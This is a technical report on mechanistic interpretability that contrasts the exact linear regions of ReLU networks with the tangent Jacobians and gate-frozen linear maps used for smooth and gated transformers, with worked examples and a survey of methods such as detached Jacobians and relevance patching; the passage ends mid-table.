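# Local Jacobians and curvature as substitutes for linear regions in smooth neural networks

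## Linear regions in ReLU networks, and why smooth activations have none

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of simple steps called layers. In a standard layer, each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, study a trained network's weights and internal values to work out what computation it performs.

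Linear functions are easy to interpret because the effect of each input on each output is a single number, regardless of the other inputs. Neural networks are not linear, but those that use a popular activation function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU) are piecewise linear. Their input space divides into regions, and within each region the network equals one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). Some researchers have proposed these regions as the basic units of interpretability. Most current language models use other activation functions and have no such regions, so they would need a different basic unit.

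### Layers, activations and the transformer

In symbols, a layer takes a vector $x$ and computes $z = Wx + b$, where training has set the weight matrix $W$ and the bias vector $b$. The entries of $z$ are the pre-activations. The layer then applies an activation function $\varphi$ to each entry. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, chains such layers together, and the smallest useful one is

$$f(x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

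Without $\varphi$ the two affine steps would collapse into one, so everything nonlinear about this network comes from the activation function.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, contains many MLPs of this shape. It carries one vector for each token (a word or a fragment of one). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, using weights that depend on the input. MLP layers act on each position separately. They project the stream linearly onto a larger set of neurons, typically four times the stream's dimension, apply $\varphi$, and add a linear projection of the result back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly on models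 without MLPs because they had found the MLP portions "much harder to get traction on".

Three activation functions matter most here:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic sigmoid. (SiLU also goes by the name Swish.) Each one multiplies the pre-activation by a gate. For ReLU the gate is 0 or 1; for GELU and SiLU it rises gradually from 0 to 1. At $z = 1$ the three functions equal 1, 0.841 and 0.731, and at $z = -1$ they equal 0, −0.159 and −0.269.

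Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed a further step for transformers, in which the gate and the quantity it scales come from two different weight matrices. The version with SiLU is

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and a final matrix projects the product back to the residual stream. SwiGLU is now a standard component of open models: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. When Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, surveyed the MLPs of 18 well-known language models, they found GELU, SiLU or a gated version of these in every one, and plain ReLU in none.

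Activation patching replaces an internal activation of a network with its value on another input and measures how the output changes. The technique will recur in this report because a linear map would answer the kind of question it is used to study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating the procedure for every layer shows where in the model the information is. Each repetition requires another run of the model, so a formula that gave the answer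 without the run would be useful.

### The affine map of a ReLU network

For a ReLU network such a formula exists, within limits. Take the small MLP above with $\varphi = \mathrm{ReLU}$ and fix an input $x$. Some pre-activations are positive and the others are not. Record this on/off pattern in a diagonal matrix $D$, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For this input, applying ReLU is the same as multiplying by $D$, so

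$$f(x) = W_2 D W_1\, x + (W_2 D b_1 + b_2).$$

Any input with the same pattern has the same $D$, and therefore the same matrix and constant. The same reasoning applies with more layers, where the matrix is the longer product $W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$.

The inputs that share a pattern are exactly those that satisfy a set of inequalities, one per neuron, specifying whether its pre-activation is positive. In the first layer these inequalities are linear in $x$. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's pre-activations are affine in $x$, so their inequalities are linear too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. A set defined by finitely many linear inequalities is a convex polytope, possibly unbounded, so linear regions are also commonly called polytopes.

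A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows all of this in numbers. Let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - 2x_2, \qquad f = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + 1 .$$

The lines $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$ cut the plane into four regions.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Region | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $z_1 > 0,\ z_2 > 0$ | $x_1 + 7x_2 - 2$ |
| on | off | $z_1 > 0,\ z_2 \le 0$ | $3x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$ |
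| off | on | $z_1 \le 0,\ z_2 > 0$ | $-2x_1 + 4x_2 + 1$ |
| off | off | $z_1 \le 0,\ z_2 \le 0$ | $1$ |

At the point $(2, 0.5)$ the pre-activations are 1.5 and 1, both neurons are on, and the output is 3.5. Patching the second input from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the output by $7 \times 0.3 = 2.1$ according to the linear map for this region, which matches the network's new output of 5.6. Patching it to 2 instead gives a predicted change of 10.5, but the true change is 6.5. The second neuron turns off when the input crosses a region boundary at $x_2 = 1$, so it contributes nothing to the true output. The old map still includes the neuron's pre-activation, now $-2$, as a contribution of $+4$, which accounts for the entire error.

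Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that the matrix of a region is also the network's Jacobian there, the matrix of first derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. Automatic differentiation can therefore compute it without the pattern being written down. They also show that not every pattern occurs. If two neurons have the same weights and different biases, the lines where they switch are parallel, and one of the four patterns is impossible because it requires two contradictory inequalities. The maximum number of regions still grows polynomially with the width of the network and exponentially with its depth. In experiments on trained networks, the growth is typically only polynomial in the number of ReLUs, but the degree of the polynomial is the dimension of the input, which for images is often above a thousand.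 Listing all the regions of a realistic network is therefore infeasible, although finding the region that contains a given input is easy.

A linear region thus supplies an exact map, such as $x_1 + 7x_2 - 2$, and the domain on which that map holds, which anyone can check from the signs of the pre-activations. The regions also partition the input space: there are finitely many of them, they overlap only at shared boundaries, where neighboring maps agree, and each is labeled by a string of zeros and ones. ReLU networks provide the map, the domain, and the partition together, but these are separate properties. A map can come without any indication of where it is accurate. Every point can have a neighborhood in which its own map works well, but these neighborhoods need not form a partition, since they may overlap and shift continuously from one point to the next. A space can also be partitioned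 into cells on which the function is not linear.

### Why interpretability researchers wanted regions

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued for using polytopes as units of interpretation. The usual units were single neurons and directions in activation space (weighted combinations of neurons). Both are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both dog noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues also found that lengthening an activation vector can change its meaning, which should not happen if its direction represents a concept and its length represents only intensity. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah. They concluded that a direction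 needs a "distribution of validity", a range within which it keeps its meaning, and that the idea that features are directions does not supply one.

Polytopes seemed to fill this gap because the network is affine inside each one. Directions therefore behave there as the linear picture requires, and the polytope's boundaries mark where that behavior is no longer guaranteed. The on/off string, called a spline code in the proposal, made huge numbers of polytopes manageable. The distance between two codes, which is the number of neurons whose state differs, roughly measures how differently the network transforms two inputs.

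The evidence for the proposal was mixed. In a trained InceptionV1, activations from images of different classes had more polytope boundaries per unit of distance between them than activations from images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers, and was absent in an untrained network. The results from scaling activations went partly against the proposal. Black and colleagues had expected the classifier's answer to change where boundaries were dense. They found a dense shell of boundaries between an activation and the origin, but scaling activations up changed the answer where boundaries were sparse. They also used a standard matrix factorization to extract a set of directions from the language model GPT2-small. These directions were largely monosemantic across many polytopes, which suggests that directions alone capture a good deal.

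Black and colleagues grouped tokens in GPT2-small by their spline codes and got sensible clusters, such as one containing "http" and "https". But GPT-2 uses GELU, so a code records only the sign of each pre-activation and doesn't correspond to a single affine map. The clusters are therefore evidence that sign patterns are informative, which is a weaker claim than the one about linear regions. Black and colleagues acknowledged that smooth activations make the edges of polytopes "curvy or even 'blurred'", pointed to earlier work on soft versions of the regions, and left open how to handle attention.

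### Smooth networks have no linear regions

A GELU network is nonlinear throughout each "blurred" region, not only near the edges. The proof takes only a few lines.

The relevant property is analyticity. A function is real-analytic if, around every point, it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. Nikolaou and colleagues use these rules to check the activation functions. The exponential is analytic and $1 + e^{-z}$ is always positive, so $\sigma$ is analytic, and so is $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$. For GELU, they integrate the power series of $e^{-t^2}$ term by term, which gives a series for $\Phi$ that converges everywhere, and the product of $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is then analytic too. The common approximation of GELU by a hyperbolic tangent is also analytic. So is the rest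 of the transformer. Softmax, which produces the attention weights, is a quotient of exponentials. Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, divides by the square root of a quantity that a small added constant keeps above zero. The whole model is therefore an analytic function of its input embeddings.

Suppose that an analytic network $f$ equals an affine map $Ax + c$ on some non-empty open set, however small. The difference $g(x) = f(x) - Ax - c$ is analytic, and $g$ and all its derivatives are zero on that set. Let $S$ be the set of all points where $g$ and all its derivatives are zero. $S$ is closed because the derivatives are continuous. It is also open because around each of its points $g$ equals a power series whose coefficients are all zero. The only non-empty subset of $\mathbb{R}^d$ that is both open and closed is $\mathbb{R}^d$, so $g$ is zero everywhere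 and $f$ is affine on its entire domain.

An analytic network that computes a nonlinear function therefore has no linear region of any size. Nikolaou and colleagues rely on a stronger theorem, due to Mityagin, that the zeros of an analytic function have zero volume unless the function is zero everywhere. It follows that any affine map agrees with the network only on a set of zero volume, such as a surface. The values of an analytic function on one small patch also determine its values everywhere else. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) use this property in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* to develop a theory of how models learn from examples in a prompt. They extend a score from instructions that occurred in pretraining to instructions that did not by continuing it analytically along a path between their embeddings.

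The proof needs more than smoothness in the usual mathematical sense of having derivatives of every order. The function that equals $e^{-1/z}$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise is smooth in this sense, but it is constant on half the line, so a network built from it could have linear regions. GELU and SiLU are not constant or linear on any interval.

The theorem sets no minimum on the size of the departure from linearity, so the departure can be too small to matter in practice. At $z = 5$, GELU falls short of $z$ by about 1.4 millionths, and SiLU by 0.033. The effect is easy to see closer to zero, where the gates are partly open. If we start again at $(2, 0.5)$ in the two-neuron network above and raise $x_2$ in steps of 0.1, each step adds exactly 0.7 to the output with ReLU. With SiLU, the first step adds 0.673 and the second adds 0.648.

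### Gating removes linear regions too

It would be natural to conclude that the smooth curve of the activation function is the whole trouble, and that putting ReLU back would restore the regions. For gated layers it would not. Shazeer also defined ReGLU, which has the form of SwiGLU but with a ReLU in the gate:

$$\mathrm{ReGLU}(x) = \max(0, Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

Each unit multiplies one function of the input by another. Where the gate is on, both factors are affine, and the product of two affine functions is quadratic. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, writes this out for a single input: with gate $Gx + g$, linear part $Ux + u$ and output weight $D$, an active neuron contributes

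$$D\left(GU x^2 + (gU + Gu)\,x + gu\right).$$

A layer of such units is piecewise quadratic, whereas an ordinary ReLU layer is piecewise linear. Reusing the earlier numbers, let $z_1$ be the gate and $z_2$ the linear part of one ReGLU unit (with biases, which Shazeer's transformer layers omit). Along the line $x_1 = 2$, the unit computes $(1 + x_2)(2 - 2x_2) = 2 - 2x_2^2$. Raising $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0.6 changes this by −0.22, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 changes it by −0.26, although the gate is on throughout. The domain is still partitioned into regions with the same straight edges as before, but the unit is no longer exactly linear within each region.

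Giving the gate separate weights does not by itself make a unit nonlinear within each region. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) studies a unit that multiplies $x^\top w$ by a gate with its own weights $u$, equal to 1 when $x^\top u \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The unit is still linear on each side of the boundary, though its output jumps when the input crosses it. Linearity disappears once the gate's value varies with the input while the gate is on.

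The bilinear layer carries this to its limit by dropping the activation function altogether:

$$\mathrm{Bilinear}(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

Here nothing switches on or off. Write $w_i$ and $v_i$ for the rows of $W$ and $V$, and $P$ for the matrix that projects the result back to the residual stream. The $k$-th output is then

$$\sum_i P_{ki}\,(w_i^\top x)(v_i^\top x) = x^\top B_k\, x, \qquad B_k = \sum_i P_{ki}\, w_i v_i^\top ,$$

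an exact quadratic form over the entire space. Stacking the matrices $B_k$ gives a third-order tensor, an array with three indices, that describes the layer completely. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that this makes bilinear layers much easier to analyze than standard MLPs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, followed this up by computing eigenvectors from the weights of trained bilinear layers, and found interpretable low-rank structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. A layer can evidently be open to analysis without having linear regions. What replaces them in this case is one quadratic description, valid everywhere, with no domain to check and no partition to navigate.

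Gating is also the part of the modern MLP that model builders have the most reason to keep. Shazeer trained transformers that differed only in the MLP, with equal parameters and computation, and compared their log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better). ReLU reached 1.677, and the smooth ungated functions were no better, with GELU at 1.679 and SiLU at 1.683. All the gated layers did better, with bilinear at 1.648, ReGLU at 1.645, SwiGLU at 1.636 and GEGLU, the gated version of GELU, at 1.633. These are single full-length runs at one modest model size, but the gaps between gated and ungated layers are several times the variation between repeated shorter runs. In these results, most of the gain came from the multiplication in the gate and little from smoothness. Queiruga suggests that gating helps because quadratic pieces fit a smooth curve better than straight ones. When shallow networks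 approximated a function of one variable, the error fell roughly as the inverse cube of the parameter count with gated layers and as the inverse square without them. This advantage is unproven in large language models.

A SwiGLU layer therefore lacks linear regions for two reasons, either of which would be enough. Attention adds another product, because it multiplies input-dependent vectors by input-dependent weights. Even a transformer with plain ReLU MLPs has exact linear regions only within each MLP, as a function of that MLP's normalized input.

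ReGLU keeps the domains and the partition, but its map on each domain is no longer linear. The bilinear layer has a single exact description and no partition. Because a layer can have some of these properties without the others, a smooth network may need a different substitute for each of the three: an affine map to use at a given activation, a measure of how far from that activation the map can be trusted, and a way of dividing the space into a manageable number of pieces, if it divides at all.

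## The Jacobian at a point, and how it differs from freezing the gates

At every activation, a smooth network has an affine approximation given by its value and first derivatives there. Several recent papers use a different map, which they get by holding the network's gates at their current values. Both maps reproduce the network's output exactly at the chosen activation. They are the same in a ReLU network but differ in a smooth one, and the difference determines what we can infer from each about the effect of changing the activation.

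### The tangent map

Let $f$ take $n$ numbers to $m$ numbers. Its Jacobian $J(x)$ is the $m \times n$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$. The tangent map at a point $x_0$ is

$$T(x) = f(x_0) + J(x_0)(x - x_0).$$

By Taylor's theorem, the error of $T$ shrinks like the square of the distance from $x_0$, so halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter. No other affine map is as accurate near $x_0$. One with a different value at $x_0$ already has an error there, and one with the same value but a different matrix has an error that shrinks only in proportion to the step.

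Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* that, for piecewise-linear networks, the tangent map's error is exactly zero close enough to $x_0$. The tangent map there is the affine map of the linear region, so it is the same for every $x_0$ in the region.

To find the Jacobian of a GELU MLP, follow a small change $\delta$ through the layers. The pre-activations $z = W_1 x + b_1$ change by $W_1\delta$. Each neuron's output changes by its own slope times the change in its pre-activation, and $W_2$ adds up the results. Hence

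$$J(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{GELU}'(z)\big)\,W_1, \qquad \mathrm{GELU}'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,p(z),$$

where $p$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. This has the form of the ReLU matrix $W_2 D W_1$, with slopes in place of the zeros and ones. The slopes are not confined to the range between 0 and 1: GELU has slope 1.083 at $z = 1$ and −0.083 at $z = -1$.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows what happens when SiLU replaces ReLU. The ReLU version has Jacobian $(1, 7)$ at both $(2, 0.5)$ and $(2, 0.6)$. With SiLU, the Jacobian is $(1.27, 6.83)$ at the first point and $(1.44, 6.61)$ at the second. The ReLU network's map exactly predicted the effect of patching the second input from 0.5 to 0.8. For the same patch, the SiLU network's tangent map at $(2, 0.5)$ predicts a change of 2.05, while the true change is 1.94.

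The Jacobian $J$ of a smooth nonlinear network is not constant on any open set. If it were, the network would be affine there, which the argument from analyticity rules out. A researcher who computes $J$ at one point and reuses it throughout a neighborhood will therefore introduce error somewhere in that neighborhood. $J$ can still be constant along particular lines. For example, if $W_1$ sends some direction to zero, moving in that direction leaves the MLP's activations and Jacobian unchanged.

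People sometimes apply a Jacobian away from the point where it was computed, and sometimes this works. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) considers statements such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Inside a language model, a function $F$ maps the representation of the subject (Miles Davis) at a middle layer to the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object (trumpet). The method computes the Jacobian of $F$ and the matching constant term at several subjects of the same relation, averages them, and uses the result as one affine map for the relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), which builds on this method, describes it as a first-order Taylor approximation around several subjects and reports that such a map can reproduce the model's predictions for new subjects. Where it does, the Jacobian must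 be useful well beyond a single point. However, the method also multiplies the averaged Jacobian by an adjustable scaling factor, which a Taylor expansion does not have.

### The extra term in gated layers, attention and normalization

With $P$ again the output projection, a SwiGLU layer is $f(x) = P\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(Wx) \odot Vx\big)$, and the product rule gives its Jacobian:

$$J(x) = P\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}'(Wx) \odot Vx\big)\,W}_{\text{through the gate}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(Wx)\big)\,V}_{\text{through the linear branch}}\Big].$$

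The term through the gate measures how the input changes the gate, scaled by the quantity that the gate multiplies. The term through the linear branch measures how the input changes that quantity with the gate held fixed. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive the same split to compare adding a vector to a model's activations with changing its weights. To first order, both methods produce a gated and an ungated term, and the gated term can be as large as the ungated one. The gated term is large for units where $Vx$ is large and the gate's slope is not close to zero.

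Attention has the same structure. A head's output is $A(x)\,W_V x$, where $A(x)$ holds the attention weights, so the Jacobian has one term from differentiating the value vectors $W_V x$ and another from differentiating the attention weights. Researchers often drop the second term. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) states that this is exact only if the derivative of the attention weights with respect to the input is zero. That derivative is generally nonzero in a trained transformer processing a real prompt.

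Normalization is the most extreme case. RMSNorm, the version in most current models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size $r(x)$. (A learned rescaling follows, which is linear and doesn't matter here.) If we ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero, its Jacobian is

$$J(x) = \frac{1}{r(x)}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right).$$

The subtracted part removes the component of a change that lies along $x$, so $J(x)\,x = 0$, as expected because doubling $x$ leaves the normalized vector unchanged. If we instead hold $r$ at its current value, the layer multiplies its input by $1/r$, and doubling $x$ doubles the output.

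### Freezing the gates of a single unit

The gate-frozen map holds every gate, attention weight and normalization factor at its value for one input $x_0$. Every operation in a bias-free transformer has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. Freezing replaces $A(x)$ with $A(x_0)$, which makes the map linear. At $x_0$ the map gives the same output as the network, because the frozen values equal the actual ones there.

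A single SiLU unit is enough to separate this from the tangent map. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, the true slope is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}'(z) = \sigma(z) + z\,\sigma'(z).$$

Freezing the gate keeps $\sigma(z)$ in the slope and drops $z\,\sigma'(z)$, the term that arises because the gate changes with $z$. At $z = 1$ the true slope is $0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928$, and the frozen slope is 0.731. The table compares the two maps, both built at $z = 1$.

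| $z$ | SiLU | Tangent map | Gate-frozen map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.197 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| 1.5 | 1.226 | 1.195 | 1.097 |

At 1.1, the tangent map is off by 0.0015 and the frozen map by 0.021. At 1.5, where the step is five times as large, the tangent map's error is about 22 times as large and the frozen map's about six times. This is roughly what one expects if the tangent map's error is quadratic in the step and the frozen map's is linear.

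The true and frozen slopes can have opposite signs. SiLU is negative for negative inputs and reaches its minimum near $z = -1.28$. At $z = -2$ its true slope is −0.091, while the frozen slope is $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$. Raising the pre-activation slightly from −2 therefore lowers the unit's output, but the frozen map predicts a rise.

The top row of the table is the one place where the frozen map wins outright, and there is a simple reason. The frozen slope is

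$$\sigma(z) = \frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(z)}{z} = \frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(z) - \mathrm{SiLU}(0)}{z - 0},$$

because $\mathrm{SiLU}(0) = 0$. This is the slope of the chord from the origin to the point on the curve. It is therefore also the average of the true slope between 0 and $z$, a first instance of averaging derivatives along a path. The frozen map describes what the unit would lose if its pre-activation went all the way to zero, and the tangent map describes what happens if the pre-activation moves a little. For ReLU the chord and the tangent have the same slope everywhere except at zero, so the distinction never came up there.

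This chord has a longer history in attribution, the practice of assigning each input a share of the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backward and divides it among the inputs of each layer. They proved that one standard form of LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, in which $\varphi(z)/z$ replaces the derivative of each activation function. This ratio is an average slope only if $\varphi(0) = 0$. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero, and they found that the attributions concentrated on a few inputs and stopped making sense. GELU and SiLU pass through the origin, so their ratios stay bounded near zero.

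For a whole network, write $f(x) = A(x)\,x$. If the input moves from $x_0$ by a small $\delta$, the product rule gives the change in output as

$$J(x_0)\,\delta = A(x_0)\,\delta + \big(\mathrm{d}A[\delta]\big)\,x_0 ,$$

where $\mathrm{d}A[\delta]$ is the first-order change in the matrix. The gate-frozen map keeps only $A(x_0)\,\delta$. The discarded part is proportional to $\delta$ too, so shrinking the step does not make it negligible by comparison.

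### An exact linear map for a language model

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (earlier titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*), carried this out for complete language models. Golden started from work on image-denoising networks with ReLU and no biases. Multiplying such a network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and any function with this property satisfies $J(x)\,x = f(x)$. Transformers lack this property, so Golden changed how their derivatives are computed, using PyTorch's "detach" operation, which makes differentiation treat a quantity as a constant without changing its value. Golden detached the variance in each normalization layer, the gating term in each MLP and the softmax output in each attention layer. The model's output stays the same, and the Jacobian that PyTorch then returns is the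 matrix of the gate-frozen map, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian.

Each input token has its own matrix. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results should give the output embedding from which the model predicts the next token. In double precision, the sum matched the output embedding with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. Golden also demonstrated the construction on Phi 4, OLMo 2, Mistral's Ministral and a distilled DeepSeek R1. Computing the full matrices for an eight-token prompt on one GPU took roughly 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B, and every new prompt requires a new computation.

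The ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input was far from the output. The difference is the constant $f(x_0) - J(x_0)x_0$, which is therefore large in a transformer, as we would expect from the normalization layer, where $J(x)\,x = 0$. Because the tangent map includes this constant, it matches the output at $x_0$ by construction, and the result is not evidence against it.

Golden then examined the matrices with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece maps one input direction (a right singular vector) to one output direction (a left singular vector), scaled by a singular value. The stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, is a rough count of the pieces that matter. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen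 3 4B, so a single piece accounts for nearly the whole matrix. In one example phrase, the stable rank of the cumulative map from the input to each layer also fell with depth.

The singular vectors decode to recognizable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading left singular vectors decode to "most" and "first", and the right ones to variants of prompt words such as "bridge" and "Marin". Some less dominant vectors decode to related concepts. For "The broken", Qwen's second singular vector decodes to Chinese words for a bicycle, a vase, a necklace and a window.

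Golden says these results hold only at the given input. The published paper describes the model as "pointwise" linear, not piecewise linear, and Golden warns in the discussion that the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different" a short distance away. Golden adds that this may matter little in language models, because real inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and never points in between. That is fair for input embeddings, but activation patching usually replaces internal activations, which are not limited to a fixed list of vectors. Swapping one token for another is also a large jump, and a map that holds only at the original token cannot predict its effect.

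### What exact reconstruction establishes

An error of $10^{-13}$ looks like overwhelming evidence for some kind of linearity. It isn't evidence of linearity near the input at all. For any nonzero vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix

$$A = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

satisfies $Ax = y$ exactly. It exists for every function whatever, including one that returns random numbers. Adding any matrix $B$ with $Bx = 0$ gives another solution. For one token of Llama 3.2 3B the matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.44 million entries, and reproducing the output imposes 3,072 equations on them. More than 9.43 million degrees of freedom remain. Those are exactly the ones that determine what the map predicts when the input moves in a direction other than its own.

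The same trivial matrix, which has rank one, helps in judging the low-rank results. Its left singular vector points along the output, so it decodes to the predicted token, and its right singular vector points along the input, so it decodes to the token in the prompt. A researcher who found only these properties in the detached Jacobian would have learned nothing beyond the model's input and output. Findings that reconstruction does not guarantee, such as the vase and the bicycle, are more informative.

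Golden also reads the frozen matrix's rank as the local dimension of the model's computation, which is risky. To first order, the number of output dimensions that a neighborhood of inputs spreads over is the rank of the true Jacobian. For RMSNorm alone, the frozen matrix is $I/r$, which has full rank, whereas the true Jacobian has rank one less because all the normalized vectors lie on a sphere. The frozen matrix's rank is too high here, and it could be too low in other layers.

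Srinivas and Fleuret's work on training one network to imitate another provides a test that applies to nearby points. They proved that matching both outputs and Jacobians is equivalent, for small noise, to matching outputs on inputs with random noise added. Two functions that agree only in value at $x_0$ can differ to first order when noise is added, but that first-order difference disappears if their Jacobians also agree. The tangent map has the same value and Jacobian as the network at $x_0$ by definition, while the gate-frozen map generally does not.

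The frozen matrix is still a principled choice among the solutions, because it is a product of the model's own weights with the gates and attention weights that the model used. Multiplying it out gives a sum over paths through the network, and each path's contribution is a quantity that the forward pass added to the output. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses this to extend the attention map to the entire model. It writes each activation as $\varphi(z)/z$ times $z$, combines the result with frozen attention and normalization, and obtains a single array that links every component of every input token to every component of every output token. For a chosen next-token score, the contributions of the input tokens add up to that score, apart from biases. The paper goes too far in calling the array a "direct local approximation" of the transformer, since the array is exact at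 one input but wrong to first order around it.

The reply has a further limit, because the model's weights and gates do not determine a unique matrix. A gated unit is a product, and one can freeze either factor. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the half-rule, which freezes the sigmoid inside SiLU and credits half of the product to each factor. The smallest gated unit, $y = \mathrm{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$, gives $y = 1.462$ at $x = (1, 2)$. The last column of the table gives the predicted change in $y$ when $x_1$ rises to 1.2. The true change is 0.382.

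| What the map holds constant | Matrix | Matrix times input | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate, $\mathrm{SiLU}(x_1)$ | (0, 0.731) | 1.462 | 0 |
| The sigmoid and $x_2$ | (1.462, 0) | 1.462 | 0.292 |
| Half-rule | (0.731, 0.366) | 1.462 | 0.146 |
| Nothing (true Jacobian) | (1.855, 0.731) | 3.317 | 0.371 |

All three frozen matrices are built from the model's own parts and reproduce the output exactly. In one, the output comes entirely from $x_2$, in another entirely from $x_1$, and in the third equally from both. Multiplying the Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output, but the Jacobian gives the best prediction of the change in the output.

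A frozen matrix can therefore be used to calculate how much of the output came along each path, given the gates the model used on this prompt and a stated convention for products. It also predicts what would happen if someone changed the input while holding the gates fixed, which is an experiment one can run. It does not predict what the model would do with the changed input when the gates are free to change. Golden tried the matrices on new inputs by blending a middle layer's activations on one prompt with the output of a detached Jacobian from the phrase "The Golden Gate". Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the matrix captures meaning. However, a matrix with one dominant singular value sends almost any input toward the same output direction, so the result may show little more than that adding a "Golden Gate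 Bridge" vector makes the model write about the bridge.

### Frozen factors in attribution graphs and relevance patching

Anthropic's attribution graphs use the same technique. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of more interpretable units called features. For each prompt, they add a correction for the substitute's errors and freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The corrected model matches the original's outputs on that prompt, but they note that it may use different mechanisms. To check, they perturb features in the original model and find that the effects are generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

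In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence in it. They suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect the frozen graph leaves out.

The experiments in *RelP* suggest that freezing can predict the effect of an intervention better than the true gradient does. Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output score, which amounts to using the tangent map for a large step. Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps this procedure but computes the gradient under freezing rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalization denominators and the gates inside GELU and SiLU, and used the half-rule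 in models with gated MLPs. They did not freeze the attention weights. They tested both methods on a standard task in which the model reads a sentence such as "After B and A went to the shop, B gave a drink to" and should name A. For 100 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged, they measured the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects of patching.

| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP |
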